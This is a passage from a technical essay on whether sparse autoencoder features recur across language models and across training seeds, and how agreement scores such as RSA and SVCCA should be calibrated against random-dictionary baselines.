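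### What the agreement would be about

Agreement that comes from pairing is still evidence that the two models' activation spaces correspond. If two random dictionaries came from models with unrelated activation spaces, no partner would lie near the right place, and the expected RSA score would be 0. However, a higher score would not show that either SAE had arranged its features in any particular way.

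In a random dictionary, chance determines each feature's direction, and the activations then determine what the feature responds to. Two features that lie close together will fire on similar text because they respond to overlapping parts of the activation space. Position and meaning are therefore linked, but only because a feature's position determines its meaning. A cross-model score can't distinguish this link from one in which training places related features together.

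The same difficulty affects some evidence from single dictionaries. Li, Michaud and colleagues grouped the features of their layer 12 SAE by how often they fired in the same blocks of 256 tokens, without using their directions. Features in the same group also tended to lie close together, and one group responded mainly to computer code and mathematics. The match between groups based on firing and groups based on direction was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled labels gave. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction, and it did better with the learned directions than with random ones, by 74 standard deviations.

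These results show that firing and direction are related in that SAE. But the second test replaced the learned directions with random ones while keeping the groups from the trained SAE's firing, so the random directions had no connection with when the features fired. In an SAE whose features fired along their own random directions, nearby features would fire together to some extent, and some grouping would appear. For example, if activations for code already lie apart from those for ordinary prose, even features with random directions would split into code features and prose features.

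## Does the agreement come from what the models learned?

Two models can have corresponding activations because they learned similar computations, because they process text with the same statistics, or because one inherited its weights from the other. Inherited weights are unlikely to explain most of the published scores, since most of the compared models have different numbers of dimensions. It is much harder to tell whether the scores come from learned computations or text statistics, and the one control experiment on this question doesn't distinguish between them.

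### How closely related are the models?

The most damaging explanation for the agreement would be that one model inherited its weights from the other, because a model can inherit an arbitrary arrangement. A model that starts from another's weights would normally keep the same number of dimensions, but the numbers differ in three of the four main comparisons by Lan and colleagues. Even Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the closest of these pairs, have 2,048 and 2,304 dimensions. In these three pairs, neither model can simply be a further-trained version of the other.

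Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B both have 4,096 dimensions, so inheritance is possible between them. Comparing their activations without rotating them could test this, because a model trained from another should keep much of the original's coordinate system. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) measured how far one layer of a Pythia-70m model rotated between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of its training. The result implies that an average direction kept a cosine of about 0.72 with its earlier position. The cosine was about 0 between separately trained copies of the model.

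The models are related in other ways. EleutherAI trained both Pythia models on the same text in the same order. Google developed both models in each Gemma pair and probably trained them on much of the same text. It may also have trained both to imitate the outputs of the same larger model, a method called distillation.

Training on the same text or imitating the same teacher does not copy directions from one model to another. If the text had no influence on which feature gets which direction, two models that started from different random weights would arrange their features differently, even with identical text or the same teacher. If they arrange them alike, the text or the teacher must have influenced the arrangement, which contradicts random organisation. The order of the text is a possible exception. If features learned at about the same time ended up close together, models trained in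 the same order could agree on an arrangement that a different order would have changed.

Shared text therefore matters more for what the arrangement reflects and how widely it holds than for whether it is random. All the SVCCA and RSA comparisons are between models from the same family, so they are weak evidence about models with different developers and training data.

### Features in models with random weights

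SAEs can find recognisable features even in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. A third used the models' original random weights from before training.

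In a control, the trained models received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe what activated each one. They tested whether the description helped the Llama model recognise which tokens activated the feature in other examples. For Pythia-6.9b, descriptions worked about as well for the randomised versions as for the trained model, while the control scored near chance. The trained and randomised versions differed more in interpretability for the smallest model, Pythia-70m. Reconstruction quality was broadly similar in the trained and randomised models.

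The features themselves differed, however. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas features in the randomised models responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which random networks may preserve or even strengthen, but they leave the cause open.

The cross-model studies use each feature's top tokens to filter features and group them by theme, which favours features tied to particular words. Many of the features they compare may therefore be ones that an SAE would also find in a randomised model. This makes the existence of matching features weak evidence of learned computation, so any stronger evidence has to come from how the features are arranged.

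A model with fully random weights is also a real example of random organisation, at least at its input. Its vector for "Tuesday" has nothing to do with its vector for "Wednesday". Two such models should have many features that fire on the same tokens but point in unrelated directions. (The match to random organisation would be less exact in later layers, where each activation also contains traces of the preceding words.)

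### Comparing a trained model with a randomised one

Lan and colleagues tested whether the sparsity of text could explain their results. They trained SAEs on a randomised Pythia-70m and compared them with SAEs trained on the original model. Only about 330 of 32,768 feature pairs (roughly 1%) passed the filters. SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, even between the same layers of the two models. The SAEs reconstructed activations about equally well, explaining an average of 71% of the variance in the randomised model and 75% in the original. Lan and colleagues conclude that their method captures the model's computational structure and not just the sparsity of the text.

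The experiment shows that two SAEs with good reconstruction don't automatically get a high geometric score. Its larger conclusion is less certain, partly because the researchers trained these SAEs on only about 1% as many tokens as EleutherAI's public ones. When they compared the two sets on the original Pythia-70m, they found almost no similarity at layers 2 and 4. SAEs that often fail to match when the underlying model is the same would probably also fail to match when one model is randomised, whatever explains the agreement between trained models.

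The randomised model also kept its trained embeddings. The residual stream carries these into later layers, so the two models' early layers should have shared some learned structure. Yet no layer reached even medium similarity. Either the random layers obscured that structure, or the method could not detect it with these SAEs.

Better-trained SAEs would still leave a more basic problem. A randomised model has learned neither how to process language nor which words occur together. It should therefore score low on agreement with a trained model whether trained models agree because of how they compute or because they have absorbed the same word statistics.

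Comparing two randomised models, each with its own random embeddings, would be more informative because it would show how much agreement the method finds when the models share only their text and general design. If such a pair got a high score, the published scores would be much weaker evidence that the agreement comes from what the models learned. Lan and colleagues do not report this comparison.

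Even if two randomised models had a low agreement score, we would still not know how much of the trained models' agreement comes from learned word statistics. The clusters and cycles that Prieto and colleagues found in small networks suggest that simple statistics may be enough to produce some of the arrangement. One could test this by comparing each dictionary with word vectors built from co-occurrence counts. If the two language models agreed with each other no better than either agreed with the word vectors, there would be little reason to attribute their agreement to more complex computation.

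### How far do decoder directions move during training?

Briefly trained SAEs may score poorly because their decoder directions are still close to the random values they started from. Korznikov and colleagues tracked how the directions changed during training in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. After 5% of training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions had hardly changed. After 10%, or about 50 million tokens, their cosine similarities with the starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8.

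Leftover randomness affects relative geometry more than it affects a single direction. If a direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start, that start accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of its squared length, and training accounts for the other 36%. The cosine between two features depends on two such directions, so if the learned parts are spread as evenly as random directions, they account for only 0.36², or about 13%, of the variance of the cosines.

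Suppose two models have learned exactly the same arrangement, but their SAEs started from different random directions and moved only this far. Apart from anything the pairing step adds, their RSA score would be about 0.13. The different starting points would hide most of the agreement between the models.

This rough estimate would fit the very low RSA scores that Lan and colleagues got with SAEs they trained themselves on 100 million tokens. It is less clear how much the estimate applies to the public SAEs used for the main results. Longer training may have moved their directions much further, and the learned parts would count for more if they were concentrated in fewer dimensions. Still, a low RSA score may partly reflect incomplete SAE training, so it isn't good evidence that the models themselves differ.

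The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained with random or nearly random directions also show how much learned directions contribute to performance. The table gives fuller results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Concept detection measures how accurately a single feature recognises a property such as sentiment. The editing score measures whether changing the features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

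| Type of SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept at a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions, matched to the spread of the activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random directions, evenly spread | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

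The paper summarises these results by saying that its baselines match fully trained SAEs, but it picks the best baseline separately for each measure, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. Fixed random directions were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so training does put useful information into the directions. But an SAE can edit facts even with mostly random directions, so good performance on these tests doesn't show that the model uses a given decoder direction.

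Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions active much more often than others. Three of the four types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequently active. If SAEs for language models behave similarly, agreement between dictionaries will mostly concern frequently active features. The rest of each dictionary could look random even if the model's rarer features were arranged systematically.

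### A rotation between separately trained models

Agreement between dictionaries might add little to what a direct comparison of activations already shows. In the experiment reported in the post *Features of SAEs are universal*, fitted rotations let the SAE from one copy of Pythia-70m reconstruct 85% to 99% of the variance in other copies' activations. McCann's paper gives the full account of that experiment.

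If two models' activations are the same up to rotation, training an SAE on each is almost like training two SAEs on one model. The dictionaries would then agree because the activations do, and any disagreement would come from the SAEs.

However, the reconstruction result only measures how well the SAE reconstructs the rotated activations, which may still differ from the first model's activations on the same tokens. In a separate experiment with a very small model trained on sequences of brackets, McCann gave the SAEs random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The SAEs accounted for 94% to 98% of the noise's variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct vectors well even if they share only these statistics with the real activations and carry none of the original information. McCann reports no noise test for the Pythia models.

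A better test of the match is whether the same feature fires on the same tokens. McCann applied one model's SAE to that model's activations and to another model's, then correlated each feature's activity between the two. Before rotation, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer. After rotation, it rose to between 0.25 and 0.44, and between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation clearly recovers a real correspondence, but individual features are far from interchangeable between the two models.

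There is also evidence of a correspondence between models of different sizes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fits affine maps, which can stretch and shift the activations as well as rotate them, between models within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. The researchers used these maps to transfer an SAE from a smaller model to a larger one and continued training from there, which saved about half the computation. This suggests that models like those in the cross-model studies have related activation spaces. If the relation involves uneven stretching, the distances between directions will differ even where the features correspond, which would lower RSA scores.

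### Can decoder cosines near 0.9 be consistent with a random rotation?

McCann also compared the SAEs' decoder directions across models without rotating them. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. Yet the rotations between the models' activations looked completely random. If each dictionary followed its own model's activations, the rotation should have removed this match, leaving an average best cosine of only about 0.16 for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions.

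McCann proposes that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinate systems. This is difficult to reconcile with how an SAE works. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activations, so if those activations are rotated, the directions that reconstruct them well must rotate too. The two decoders can stay aligned only if reconstruction does not depend much on their exact directions.

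A shared starting point would explain the result better. If McCann trained every SAE from the same random starting directions, and the directions moved only a little, the dictionaries would match regardless of what the models had learned. Two directions that each keep a cosine of 0.96 with a common start, and otherwise move in unrelated ways, have a cosine of 0.96², or about 0.92, with each other. McCann used 65,536 tokens to train and evaluate the SAEs, far fewer than the 50 million after which Korznikov and colleagues still found cosines near 0.8. But how far the directions moved also depends on the number and size of the training steps, so it can't be inferred from the number of tokens alone.

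The paper does not report whether the SAEs shared their starting values, so this explanation is an inference. It would be easy to check in the released code, or by retraining the SAEs from different starting directions. If the explanation is right, retraining should lower the average best cosine to about 0.16. In the original SAEs, a feature in one should usually match the feature with the same index in another, since neither would have moved far from their shared starting direction.

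A shared starting point is a more likely explanation for the agreement than rotations that are less random than they appear. McCann tested the rotations' overall size and eigenvalues, but moving every coordinate along by one place would pass both tests despite being completely regular. Such a shift could preserve a dictionary whose directions lay along the coordinate axes. McCann also compared the rotations with reorderings of the coordinates, though, and found them no closer to one than a random rotation would be.

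The high raw cosines are not evidence that the models arrange their features alike. Lan and colleagues avoid this particular problem because they use measures that ignore rotation and mostly compare models with different numbers of dimensions.

### Shared activity without shared directions

Even a real correspondence between activations may not depend on how features are arranged. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a model in which inputs activate the same features everywhere, but each network has its own directions for them. In simplified form, a network's activation for input X is:

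f(X) = z₁(X)m₁a₁ + z₂(X)m₂a₂ + … + noise

Here zᵢ(X) is 1 if feature i applies to the input and 0 otherwise. It depends only on the input, so it is the same for every network. The feature's strength mᵢ and direction aᵢ can differ between networks, and the strength can also vary with the input.

Suppose every input activates 100 features at equal strength, and two inputs share 30 of them. If the feature directions are random in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between the two activations will be about 0.30, give or take 0.02. Another network with different random directions would give almost the same cosine.

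Bangachev and colleagues trained SAEs on a range of image and text models and found that the sparse codes often agreed better across models than the original activations did, as one would expect if the models are alike mainly in which features are active. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about frequent words than about rare ones. They attribute this to noise, since a model has fewer examples of a rare word to learn from. If they are right, part of the agreement between models depends on how often a word appeared in the training text.

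Under the model, the same inputs will be close neighbours in different networks, but the overall geometry may differ. Two unrelated inputs have few or no active features in common, so the small cosine between them depends mostly on chance overlaps between directions. These overlaps would differ between randomly organised networks.

An accurate rotation would be evidence against random organisation because it has to match the whole geometry, not only the close neighbours. Two networks could have the same 32,768 features, all equally active, but with unrelated random directions in 512 dimensions. A rough calculation suggests that even the best rotation would then give an average cosine of only about 0.1 between corresponding activations. The cosine could be much higher if a few hundred features accounted for most of the variance, because a rotation could align those features whatever their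 original arrangement. McCann does not report this cosine for the Pythia models, and interpreting it would also require knowing how many features account for most of the variance.

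## What can agreement between models mean if two dictionaries of one model disagree?

An SAE's dictionary depends on the random seed as well as on the model. When researchers train two SAEs on the same activations and change only the seed, many features in one dictionary have no close counterpart in the other. This disagreement also affects agreement scores between dictionaries from different models, so those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how two dictionaries of one model would score.

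### A reference level for cross-model scores

Suppose two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B that differed only in their random seed had an RSA score of 0.25. A dictionary for Gemma-2-9B would be unlikely to match either of them better than they match each other. The published cross-model score of 0.195 would then be close to the highest possible, and the two models might arrange their features almost identically. If the two SAEs instead scored 0.9, the same cross-model score would point to a large difference between the models.

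Neither cross-model study reports such a reference score for the public Gemma-2 SAEs. One can't be computed from those SAEs, because Google DeepMind started them all from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026) learned this from the team that trained the SAEs and report it in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

The shared seed probably has little effect on the score between the 2B and 9B models. Their coordinate systems are unrelated, so features that started from related directions would fire on different text, and the pairing step would rarely match them. The seed could matter more between Gemma-2-9B and its instruct version, whose activation spaces probably have nearly the same orientation. Some of their features could match because they stayed close to the same starting directions.

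### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the output of one feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for each SAE and varied only the random starting weights. Since both dictionaries describe the same activation space, the researchers could compare directions without allowing for rotation.

They paired the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximise the total cosine similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions, which determine what activates each feature. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. An earlier post by EleutherAI explains the threshold, which excludes over 99% of the features whose two pairings disagree.

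By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42% of them. (The earlier post gives 53%, and the paper does not explain the change.) For SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. As more SAEs were trained, more features found counterparts, but slowly. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

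Many of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted where it fired with 87% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on something else, and the alignment between the two was only 0.10.

Some features that miss the threshold are still related. Where the two pairings disagreed, the average cosine was 0.33, while the best match among 32,768 random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would be about 0.15. A strict count of shared features therefore leaves out some partial agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activation space, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

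### Lan and colleagues' within-model controls

Lan and colleagues also applied their procedure to pairs of SAEs for a single model. An SAE compared with itself scored 99% to 100% on every measure, as expected. Pairs of SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-70m had an average SVCCA score of only 0.376. The first layer scored high and later layers scored very low, whereas the middle layers scored highest in the comparisons between models.

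The score of 0.70 between two Gemma models is higher than the score between two SAEs of one model in the seed test. This is more likely because the seed test used Lan and colleagues' own SAEs, which had trained on only 100 million tokens, than because different models agree better than one model agrees with itself.

To see how much SAE quality matters, Lan and colleagues compared different layers of Pythia-70m with one another. EleutherAI's SAEs showed notable similarity between middle and later layers, but the briefly trained ones showed almost none for some of these pairs. Layers 1 and 5 gave the opposite result. The two sets of SAEs also differed in their training text and in the number of features active on each token, so training length may not be the only cause.

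SAE training length can't explain why the small one-layer model scored 0.94 after filtering. The model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and its SAEs were trained for 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 123 million tokens. This is hardly more than the Pythia SAEs received, yet about 80% of the features stayed in the comparison in one version of the test, against the usual 2% to 4% for Lan and colleagues' own Pythia SAEs.

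The simpler model may have been easier to split into features, but the type of SAE also differed. The TinyStories SAEs used ReLU with a penalty on the size of the code. The Pythia SAEs used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed. So neither 0.94 nor 0.376 is a good reference level for the main comparisons between models.

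### Reconstruction settles before the directions do

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately long before its decoder directions become reproducible. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares the similarity of dictionaries trained from different seeds with the level expected for random dictionaries. When SAEs were trained with little computation on stored activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the random level, so by this measure two dictionaries of one model matched hardly better than two random ones. Korznikov and colleagues similarly found that SAEs with frozen random directions can perform well on several tests.

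Longer training does raise the agreement. Liu (2026), in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tracked it in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the average best cosine between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random level.

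On Pythia-410M, the agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level. The random level falls as the number of dimensions grows, so the larger ratio doesn't mean that the dictionaries matched better. For dictionaries of 1,000 to 10,000 features in Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions, the random level is only about 0.1, which would make the average best cosine about 0.5.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured how agreement grows with the amount of training data in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. By Paulo and Belrose's definition, the proportion of shared features in one type of TopK SAE rose from 2% to 17% to 29%, although reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data. For ReLU SAEs, the proportion rose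 from 28% to 41% to 47%.

Far more features had the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings when pairs with any cosine similarity were included. In the TopK SAEs, the share of features with the same partner was already 67% at 5 million tokens and reached 83% at 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that recognisable counterparts emerge early in training.

Shared starting weights may better explain the agreement, as with McCann's dictionaries. In two of the three published examples of matched features, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. If the SAEs had different starting weights and at least 16,384 features, the chance of each such match would be at most 1 in 16,384. If they did start from the same weights, the true agreement between different seeds could be lower than all of these figures.

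### Which features recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how reliably each feature recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs.

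This figure is well above the shares that Paulo and Belrose found. One likely reason is that Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder directions to match, though the models, layers and dictionary sizes also differed. Relative geometry depends only on decoder directions, so the higher figure is more relevant to the cross-model scores.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The table gives their results for several types of SAE on the same layer. JumpReLU, the type Google used for its Gemma-2 SAEs, learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

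| Type of SAE | Features active per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 5% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 10% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 12% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 3% | 62% |

In the main setting, more training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

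For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 56% of the features in a TopK SAE were stable and only 1% were unstable. These figures allow a rough estimate of the missing reference level, the RSA score between two dictionaries of one model. If features in one dictionary have cosines of at least 0.7 with their partners in the other, and the remaining differences are random, the score should be at least about 0.7², or roughly 0.5. The pairs that passed the filters between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B scored only 0.195, so differences between seeds probably don't explain most of the shortfall. Either the two models arrange their features differently, or their SAEs differ in some other way.

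Feature stability also seems to depend on what the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, but many features were still interpretable, as they were in the randomised Pythia models. Recurrence is therefore a better sign of learned structure than interpretability is.

Typical stable features fired on reflexive pronouns or on the phrase "no longer", while typical unstable ones fired on fragments such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The comparison used this ratio because unstable features fire less often.

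Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether stable features, those that recur in other dictionaries, can be predicted from one dictionary alone. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m and measured each feature's crowding, defined as its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. Combining crowding with five other measurements raised this to 87%, while firing frequency alone gave 61%.

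Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave an SAE more freedom to choose its directions. To check whether dense packing alone could produce the result, they randomly rotated the other dictionary, which keeps its internal geometry but removes any correspondence with the first. After the rotation, crowding predicted the best matches no better than chance.

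The share of stable features depended heavily on the SAE's settings. With 64 features active per token, 64% of the features were stable, but with 256 active, only 3% were. Most features in the SAEs with 256 active never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. All the SAEs were also trained on the text in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think probably made the dictionaries easier to match.

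### What the filters select

A feature that doesn't recur in a second SAE for its own model is unlikely to have a good counterpart in an SAE for another model. The cross-model filters, which typically keep about a fifth of the pairs, should therefore select mostly stable features. No published study seems to have checked this directly, but if it is right, a high score between models applies only to the reproducible part of each dictionary.

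If 30% of the features recur, as in the Llama SAEs, only 9% of the distances RSA would compare across the whole dictionary are between two recurring features.

The crowding result suggests that the selected features are unusual in another way. An isolated feature is nearly perpendicular to all the others, so its distances are almost equal and their ranking is mostly noise. Features with close neighbours have a wider range of distances, so RSA has more structure to detect. If the filters favour crowded features, they could raise the score above that of an equally well-matched but more typical selection.

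The agreement can still be important. Stable features account for most of the reconstruction, so a finding about them may cover most of what the SAE captures. But the scores don't support extending that finding to the rest of the dictionary.

### Are shared subspaces enough?

Lan and colleagues can reply to the disagreement between seeds that their hypothesis requires only similar feature spaces, not the same features. They describe their own seed result, which averaged 0.376, as a form of weak universality.

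Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best support for this reply. Individual unstable features rarely recur across SAEs, but the subspace they occupy does. The main directions of this subspace in one SAE accounted for the unstable features of another almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one SAE worked nearly as well on others.

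They propose that an SAE can describe the same region using different sets of directions, and they tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. A feature from the plane recurred only about 25% of the time, although the plane itself was recognisable in each SAE. The test shows that this mechanism can produce instability, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a language model.

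Lim and colleagues argue against one version of this explanation, in which a shared subspace is so full of directions that any feature would have a close match. Such a match would often fire on different tokens from the feature. But stable features and their matches had a median activation correlation of 0.90, while the median for second-best matches was 0.03 or less. This test covers only the features that recur, so the subspace explanation could still be right for those that don't.

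Even if it is right, shared subspaces are weak evidence against random organisation. Two full dictionaries of one model will normally span the same space however their features are arranged, because thousands of varied directions fill all of its dimensions. The subspace of the unstable features is smaller but still large, with an effective size of 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Randomly reassigning the directions among the unstable features would leave this subspace unchanged but remove any link between position and meaning within it.

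The recurring subspace does support a coarser link between a feature's position and the kind of thing it responds to. Unstable features tend to respond to fragments of words, and they occupy a recognisable region. That would be unlikely if meanings were assigned to directions at random across the whole dictionary. However, we can't tell from this whether related fragments lie close together.

Two models could share every subspace and still have low SVCCA or RSA scores if their SAEs learned different directions within each subspace, because both measures depend on individual feature pairs.

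*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement in the shapes that several features describe together. A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape in activation space, such as the circle of weekdays. One SAE can cover such a shape with features that each respond to one stretch of it, and another SAE can divide it in different places. Different SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B matched only weakly in their decoder directions, but their codes matched strongly on inputs from a single manifold.

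This plausibly explains how dictionaries can differ while describing the same thing. But Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE must preserve the geometry of the activations if it reconstructs them well. All their SAEs reconstruct the same model's activations, so strong agreement on a manifold is largely to be expected. This agreement supports the idea that the shape belongs to the model's activations, but it doesn't show that another model has the same shape.

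Their results also cast doubt on using decoder directions to look for organisation. They took three features for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature) and tried to recover the groups. Measures of which features fire together separated the concepts clearly, but decoder cosines did not. Nine features are a small sample, but if this is common, two models could organise a concept the same way without this showing in the distances that RSA compares.

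## How could agreement be tested with the pairing step included?

The most direct test would pair, filter and score random dictionaries in the same way as the real ones, then compare the scores. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test for paired SAE features, but the statistical method already exists in work by Gröger and colleagues on vision and language models.

### Calibrating a score against chance

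Gröger and colleagues compare a similarity score with a set of null scores, which come from the same analysis after the relationship under test has gone. To get them, they shuffle the rows of one matrix and compute the similarity again, at least 200 times. The threshold τ is roughly the value that only 5% of the null scores exceed. The calibrated score is:

calibrated score = (observed score − τ)/(maximum score − τ), or 0 if the observed score is below τ

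A perfect match still scores 1, and a score that chance often produces becomes 0. If SVCCA kept one component, as its shuffled averages suggest, τ would be about 0.40 for the 24 emotion features in the Pythia models, and their score would fall from 0.83 to 0.71. For the 21 country features in the Gemma models, τ would be 0.43, so their score would fall from 0.39 to 0. The whole-layer score of 0.70 for the Gemma-2 models would hardly change.

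If researchers searched for a high score, the test needs to repeat that search each time it shuffles the rows. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, and the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues therefore write that "the null distribution must match the entire analysis pipeline", including any selection. They simulated models whose layers were independent random numbers and found that the highest score rose with the number of layers. Repeating the whole search after every shuffle removed this effect, but calibrating each pair of layers separately did not.

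They used the method to test the claim that models converge on the same representation as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images. They measured similarity with linear CKA, which reflects the overall geometry, and neighbourhood overlap, which is the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both spaces.

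Before calibration, linear CKA and neighbourhood overlap both rose with the capability of the language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbourhood overlap stayed near 0.85. All 204 pairs were still significantly similar by both kinds of measure after calibration, but the evidence that overall similarity grows with capability was much weaker. Further tests suggested that the models agree on which items are close together but not on how close they are.

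The rows in this study are inputs with a known pairing, so the researchers only had to account for the choice of layer. For SAE features, that choice matters little, because with about 3,300 feature pairs and one component, even the best of 100 unrelated layer pairs would have an SVCCA score of only about 0.05. The larger risk comes from searching for each feature's partner among 16,384 candidates.

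Ognev and colleagues give an example of selection creating agreement between SAEs. They compared their shared SAE with SPARC, an earlier method that also trains one dictionary for several models. SPARC had the higher activation correlations when all the models jointly chose which features were active. When each model chose alone, the shared SAE had the higher correlations, so part of SPARC's apparent agreement had come from the joint choice.

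### Scrambling the tokens removes too much

One way to include the pairing step in the null is to scramble the order of model B's tokens before computing activation correlations. Every feature in B would keep the same activation values, but they would no longer line up with model A's. The researchers would then pair, filter and score the features as usual.

Bangachev and colleagues use a related test of whether the sparse features of two models are independent. They reorder one model's features to get the highest possible correlation with the other's, so the search for the best match is part of their statistic. Their test covers only the features' activations, not their directions.

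Scrambling the tokens would make the null too easy to beat. Pairing can create agreement between random dictionaries only if the two models' activation spaces correspond, and scrambling destroys that correspondence. Paired features would then point in nearly unrelated directions, and the null's RSA score would be close to 0 even if pairing had produced all of the published score. Beating this null would show only that the two models' activations are related.

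The null score might not be exactly 0. The scramble moves all of model B's features in the same way, so features that fire together in A would still tend to get partners that fire together in B. Rare features would also tend to get rare partners. This matching by frequency could affect a one-component SVCCA score if the largest axis follows firing frequency.

### Random directions with real activations

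A more demanding null would keep both models' real activations and randomise only the directions. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies the same principle when testing whether a direction that separates two classes under some conditions also separates them under others. Its null shuffles the coordinates separately within each condition, which destroys any direction that is consistent across conditions, and leaves the rest of the analysis unchanged.

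Korznikov and colleagues have already worked out how to build suitable random dictionaries. A test for paired features could use their method as follows:

1. Estimate the covariance of each model's activations at the chosen layer. Korznikov and colleagues used 100,000 tokens.
2. Draw as many directions as the real SAE has from a bell-curve distribution with that covariance, and scale each to length 1.
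3. Train an encoder to decide when each feature fires, while keeping the directions fixed.
4. Run the usual text through both models, then pair, filter and score the features exactly as for the real SAEs.
5. Repeat with new random directions, and use the resulting scores to set τ.

The calibrated score would then measure agreement beyond what pairing can create. The published RSA score of 0.195 would become 0.18 if only 5% of random dictionaries scored above 0.02, and 0.05 if that threshold, τ, were 0.15.

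The test would take a lot of compute but is feasible. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 processor for each SAE. At that rate, training 20 random dictionaries for each of two models would take about 480 hours, and longer for larger models. With 20 null scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. More null scores would be better, although scores for whole layers should vary little between draws.

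### Why the covariance matters

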